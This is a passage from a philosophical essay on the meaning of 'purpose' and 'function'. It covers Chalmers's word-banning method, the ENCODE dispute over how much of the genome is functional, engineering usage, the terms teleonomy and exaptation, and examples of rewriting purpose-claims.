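Some of the remaining disagreement is factual. Dora expects ten officers to prevent 200 burglaries a year, while Emil expects them to prevent 20. The city could test this by adding patrols in some districts and comparing the results with those in the rest. Suppose the trial convinces both councillors that the new officers could prevent either 60 burglaries or 15 assaults in the home. Dora may still want them to work on burglaries and Emil on quarrels.

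The chair could then ban "should". Dora and Emil would switch to "better" or "more urgent", and if the chair banned those too, they couldn't state their disagreement. Chalmers doesn't think this makes such a disagreement verbal. He thinks some concepts are so basic that nobody can restate a dispute about them in simpler terms, and suggests that the moral "ought" is one of these "bedrock" concepts. "Purpose" doesn't seem to be one, at least in this argument, because Dora and Emil could state their whole disagreement without it.

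The ban helped them because each had cited a fact about the force as if it settled where the ten officers should go. Neither the charter nor the timesheets settle that. They now have to compare burglaries with assaults, which is harder but is what they disagreed about.

People can't always ban a word. If the charter lets the force spend money only "for the purposes of the force", a court has to decide what that phrase covers. Chalmers accepts that words matter in cases like this, and also when a word such as "torture" affects how people regard an act.

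*Chalmers's Subscript Gambit, the Importance of Topics, and Lack of Control*, a chapter on Chalmers's method, raises two objections to treating the method as a full account of how to improve our concepts. The method includes no theory of when people are still talking about the same topic, and it assumes that we control what our words mean. The objection about control is a good one for public argument. Dora can say "purpose₂" in committee, but the local paper will leave out the subscript and report that she thinks the police exist to look after drunks. But she and Emil only need to control what they mean by the word for an afternoon to find out what they disagree about.

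Chalmers also recommends asking what roles we want a concept to play, then looking for whatever can play each one. He expects that, for most philosophical terms, different concepts will fill different roles. He applies this to Millikan's theory of meaning, which she presents as a theory of what meaning really is. He thinks she should claim only that what her theory describes can explain much of what meaning was supposed to explain. It would then hardly matter whether a swamp creature could speak meaningfully. The same could be said about whether a swamp heart "really" has a function.

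### How much of the human genome is functional?

The ENCODE Project Consortium (2012), a large group of geneticists, reported in *An Integrated Encyclopedia of DNA Elements in the Human Genome* that it could assign "biochemical functions for 80% of the genome" after combining 1,640 data sets from 147 cell types. The result surprised many biologists, who thought that most human DNA was "junk" that neither helps nor harms the person carrying it.

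The consortium had defined its term. A functional element was a stretch of DNA that encodes a defined product, such as a protein, or shows a reproducible "biochemical signature", such as a protein attaching to it. The percentage depends heavily on which signs of activity one counts. According to the same paper:

- 1.2 per cent of the genome codes for proteins.
- 8.1 per cent lies in regions where the scientists found certain DNA-binding proteins attached.
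- 62 per cent appears in long RNA molecules or in the known parts of genes that end up in RNA.
- 80.4 per cent takes part in at least one of the biochemical events they measured, in at least one type of cell.

The paper also cited estimates that 3 to 8 per cent of the genome is under purifying selection, meaning that natural selection tends to remove mutations there because they do harm. It noted that some other estimates were much higher. In a genome of about three billion DNA letters, 3 to 8 per cent is 90 to 240 million letters, compared with the roughly 2.4 billion that the consortium called functional.

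Graur, Zheng and Price (2013), in *On the Immortality of Television Sets*, attacked the 80 per cent figure. They put the share of the genome under purifying selection at less than 10 per cent. They argued that if 80 per cent were functional, at least 70 per cent would have a function that no mutation could ever damage, which would be absurd. They also accused the consortium of a logical fallacy. Functional DNA often shows biochemical activity, but it doesn't follow that DNA showing such activity is functional.

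The argument about mutations works against anyone who thinks that 80 per cent of the genome does something the body needs, but not against the consortium's definition taken literally. A mutation could stop a protein from attaching to a piece of DNA without affecting the person's health. Under that definition, though, "functional" means much less than most readers would expect.

The consortium's concept was even looser than the inconsistently applied causal role that Graur and colleagues described. Cummins required a part to help explain some ability of the whole, whereas the 2012 definition only required something to happen at a piece of DNA reliably enough for scientists to detect it again. This is closer to a regular effect, the sense in Beer's slogan. *An Evolutionary Classification of Genomic Function*, which Graur and others published in 2015, compares the mistake to saying, after a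 car has hit a pedestrian, that the bonnet's function is to harm the pedestrian and the pedestrian's function is to dent the bonnet.

If we ban "functional", part of the dispute disappears. The critics could accept that most of the genome shows some biochemical activity, though they also thought that the consortium's methods inflated the amount. Biologists would still disagree about how much of the genome does anything that matters to the organism. Mattick and Dinger (2013), in *The extent of functionality in the human genome*, defended high estimates. They argued that the usual way of measuring purifying selection is circular, because it compares DNA with sequences already assumed to be useless. They also pointed out that regulatory DNA can change more freely over time than protein-coding DNA.

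This is a proper scientific argument, but later estimates have been far below 80 per cent. *Mutational Load and the Functional Fraction of the Human Genome* (2020) reports that studies comparing species find between 3 and 15 per cent of the genome under purifying selection. Methods that allow for fast-changing DNA tend to give the higher figures. In *On causal roles and selected effects*, Doolittle and Brunet (2017) maintain that most of the genome is junk and that the case for dropping the term "junk DNA" rests on conflating different meanings of "function".

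### Separate words for DNA

Several critics proposed clearer terms. In *Distinguishing between “Function” and “Effect” in Genome Biology* (2014), Doolittle, Brunet and colleagues suggested that every structure in the genome has effects but only some have functions. Graur's 2015 classification goes further and divides the genome by selected effect. DNA is functional if selection maintains either its exact sequence or only its presence, as when it keeps two genes the right distance apart. The rest is "rubbish", either harmless "junk" or harmful "garbage".

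Linquist, Doolittle and Palazzo (2020), in *Getting clear about the F-word in genomics*, want biologists always to specify which sense of "function" they mean. They also distinguish between selection that explains a trait's origin and selection that explains why it is still there. Syncytin genes, for example, came from ancient viruses, which used them to fuse with the cells they infected. Mammals that inherited the genes now use them to fuse cells in the placenta. Selection on viruses explains how the genes became good at fusing cells, and selection on mammals explains why we still have them. A biologist who says only "selected effect" therefore hasn't specified which kind of selection they mean.

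ENCODE's wording also changed. In 2020, *Expanded encyclopaedias of DNA elements in the human and mouse genomes* defined functional elements as those that specify a product or have biochemical activities with "mechanistic roles in gene or genome regulation". This is much closer to a causal-role definition, because the activity now has to contribute to something. *Perspectives on ENCODE*, published the same year, refers to "candidate" elements that "may serve functional roles".

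The new wording has not ended the dispute. *Genomic indicators of gene function*, a more recent assessment of the genome, still contrasts the view that activity indicates function with the demand for evidence of selection. It treats "junk" as the default assumption until there is evidence of a function. This adds a disagreement about the burden of proof, which no choice of words will settle.

In 2012 the consortium defined "function" explicitly, but its claim caused trouble because people already used that word for what hearts do. If it had announced that 80 per cent of the genome was "biochemically active", it would have got less attention, and its critics would have had much less to object to. Someone who defines "purpose" as "regular effect" and then publishes a report on the purpose of the courts can expect the same reaction.

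### Twenty engineers and a pump

Engineers also use "function" loosely, but it is less clear that this harms them. The design researcher Claudia Eckert and her colleagues asked 20 engineers to analyse the functions of the same hydraulic pump. The engineers' analyses differed considerably, partly because they had different notions of what a function was.

For example, one engineer may say that the function of a rubber seal in such a pump is to press against the shaft, another that it is to keep the oil in, and a third that it is to let people use the pump without making a mess. All three can be right. Pieter Vermaas, who helped develop the theory of use plans, distinguishes three such meanings of "function" in engineering: the behaviour designers intend, the effect they want from that behaviour, and the purpose for which they designed the thing.

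Vermaas argues that this flexibility is useful. A full account of a product would start from the user's goals and actions, then cover the functions the product needs for those actions, the behaviour that provides those functions and the physical structure that produces the behaviour. Engineers rarely need all of this at once. Somebody choosing a type of rubber can go straight from "press against the shaft" to the material, and somebody talking to a customer can go straight from a clean floor to "it needs a seal". A word that can refer to different parts of the account lets each of them skip the steps that don't matter to the task.

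This is convincing when the engineers share a drawing and can ask one another questions, but less so when they put their descriptions into a database. Someone who searches it for every part that keeps oil in will miss the seal if a colleague recorded it as pressing against a shaft. Engineers also have an advantage over Dora and Emil, because they mostly agree about what makes a good pump. Two engineers who describe the seal differently would probably still agree that it should not leak.

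### Teleonomy and exaptation

Biologists have twice tried to improve matters by coining a new word, with different results. Pittendrigh hoped that "teleonomy", his 1958 term for goal-directedness, would rid biology of the idea that a goal causes the behaviour directed at it. He wrongly attributed that idea to Aristotle.

Other biologists soon used the word for different things. Ernst Mayr applied it to behaviour controlled by a genetic programme, such as a bird's migration. George Williams used it to name the science of what traits are for. Jacques Monod used it for the "project" of passing on hereditary information, which he thought all living things have, and he included both the behaviour and the body parts that serve it. Mayr complained that he could no longer tell Monod's teleonomy from adaptation in general. In 1987 the behavioural scientist Nicholas Thompson observed that the word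 had not caught on.

The word "teleonomy" had also become less necessary. In the 1970s philosophers such as Wright made it respectable to explain a trait by what it does, so biologists had little reason left to avoid the word "teleology". In *Evolution 'On Purpose'*, Corning, Kauffman and colleagues (2023) have revived "teleonomy" for the "internal" purposiveness of living things, which they think has had a major influence on evolution. That may be true, but the word doesn't help to establish it. Someone unsure whether the ball in the bowl is goal-directed will be just as unsure whether it is teleonomic.

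"Exaptation" did better. Stephen Jay Gould and Elisabeth Vrba introduced it in 1982 for useful features that selection did not originally shape for their present use. One of their examples, taken from Darwin, is the gaps between the bones of a baby's skull. These let the head squeeze through the birth canal, but young birds and reptiles have them too and only have to break out of an egg, which suggests that the gaps did not evolve to make birth easier.

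The older term for such features was "preadaptation", which suggests that evolution was preparing for the later use. "Exaptation" avoids this, and biologists can look for the difference it describes by comparing species or studying fossils. Many biologists still use the term, but it has limits, because selection usually modifies a feature further after it acquires a new use. A flight feather is an exaptation if we consider the first feathers, but an adaptation if we consider the changes that made it stiff and asymmetrical. Dennett objected that every adaptation is an exaptation if one looks far enough back.

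Gould and Vrba also proposed that biologists should say "function" only for what a feature evolved to do, and "effect" for its other uses. Few biologists did, so Doolittle and his colleagues still needed to recommend much the same distinction 32 years later. Biologists adopted "exaptation", a new word for something they had no good name for, but they didn't give up an old meaning of "function", which they used every day.

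### Dropping the word altogether

Some of the people who argued online about California's high-speed railway wanted to stop talking about the purposes of such projects. They denied that a compromise has a single purpose, and they complained that the word implies blame. If someone says that the railway's purpose is to provide jobs, listeners will think that somebody planned it that way and deceived the voters, when the managers may just be bad at building railways. One critic thought it much better to say that a system isn't achieving its purpose than to say that it has some other purpose, unless the speaker means that a designer really wanted the other thing. Another argued that something is wrong with the word "purpose" if even people who take care over words keep having the same argument about it.

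Ratti and Germain, in *A Relic of Design*, make a similar case against the notion of function in biology, arguing that its difficulties are "intrinsically and irremediably" part of it. They argue that physiologists began assigning functions when people believed that organisms were designed, and still do so in much the same way. This history may explain why the word "function" causes puzzles, but it doesn't show that physiologists should give it up. People still use the Great Bear to find north, though they no longer believe the stories that gave the constellations their names.

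One participant in the railway argument, however, thought it fine for "purpose" to describe several things, since a project's outcomes can differ from anyone's intentions and we want to be able to notice this. The word is also short, and nearly everyone understands it. A patient who asks a nurse "What's this tube for?" wants to know what it does for her and why the doctors put it in, and "It drains the fluid from your chest" answers both questions. If the nurse asked which sense of "for" she meant, the patient would reasonably think the nurse was hiding something.

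Dropping "purpose" would also achieve less than its critics hope, because the likely replacements are ambiguous in the same way. "Aim", "role" and "mission" can each mean what someone wants, what a thing does or what it ought to do. Even "function", which scientists often prefer because it sounds more exact, was the subject of the ENCODE dispute. Dora and Emil made progress because the chair had banned the synonyms too, so they had to describe charters, timesheets and burglaries.

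The complaint about blame is stronger, and it supports a narrower rule. Anyone who uses "purpose" to accuse somebody should be ready to say who intended the result. The rule doesn't apply to the nurse, because she isn't accusing anyone.

### Four sentences rewritten

A careful speaker can spell out what "purpose" leaves open: which sense is meant, whose purpose it is, which standard applies, and whether the "ought" is standard-relative or authoritative.

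"This thermostat is supposed to keep the room at 20 degrees" could be rewritten as "The manufacturer intends this thermostat to hold a room at the temperature marked on the dial. By that standard the room ought to be at 20, and it is at 18." This makes clear that the purpose is the manufacturer's intention and that the "ought" is standard-relative. An engineer then knows that the feedback loop may be working perfectly, and will check the sensor and the markings on the dial. But the new version is more than twice as long, and a householder who rings the shop will get the same replacement thermostat by using the original sentence.

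"His heart isn't doing what it's for" could become: "Natural selection favoured hearts because they circulated blood. His heart can't circulate enough, so it malfunctions by the standard of that selected effect. He wants to live, which gives his doctors good reason to treat him." The function isn't anybody's purpose, and the new version shows that the authoritative "ought" comes from the patient's interests instead of from evolution. But the speaker has now taken sides in a philosophical dispute. Harvey could have said the original sentence in 1628, and a surgeon who prefers the organisational theory can say it today, but neither could say the new one.

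Replacing "purpose" changes an accusation more. Someone who says "The real purpose of the police is to protect their own budget" might mean: "The chief and her deputies intend to keep the budget growing, and they leave burglaries unsolved for that reason. They ought to stop, because people are losing their savings." The accuser has now specified whose intention it is and given the victims' losses as an authoritative reason to stop, but needs evidence about the chief's motives. Without that evidence, the accuser can make a weaker claim: "The budget has grown for six years while the force has solved fewer burglaries. By the standard in its charter, it ought to be solving more." This describes a regular effect, which is nobody's purpose in particular, and its "ought" is standard-relative. In either case, the accuser can no longer suggest a plot without having to prove it. That is mostly good,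 although a resident with a well-founded suspicion and no access to the files may find it harder to get anyone to listen.

The councillor who says "The purpose of this hospital is to cure patients, and it's failing" could instead say: "The council funds this hospital intending it to cure people. By the standard of what similar hospitals achieve with similar patients, it ought to cure 80 per cent of those with pneumonia, but it cures 65. The managers have good reason to put this right, because patients who could have lived are dying." This separates the council's intention, a standard-relative "ought" (the 80 per cent) and the managers' authoritative reason to act. Opponents can now check the figures, or argue that the patients are older than those elsewhere. They can also see that the managers would have the same reason to act if the council had intended something else. But the nurses who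 look after the dying, the donors and the managers could all have agreed with the original sentence, and some of them will not agree with this version.
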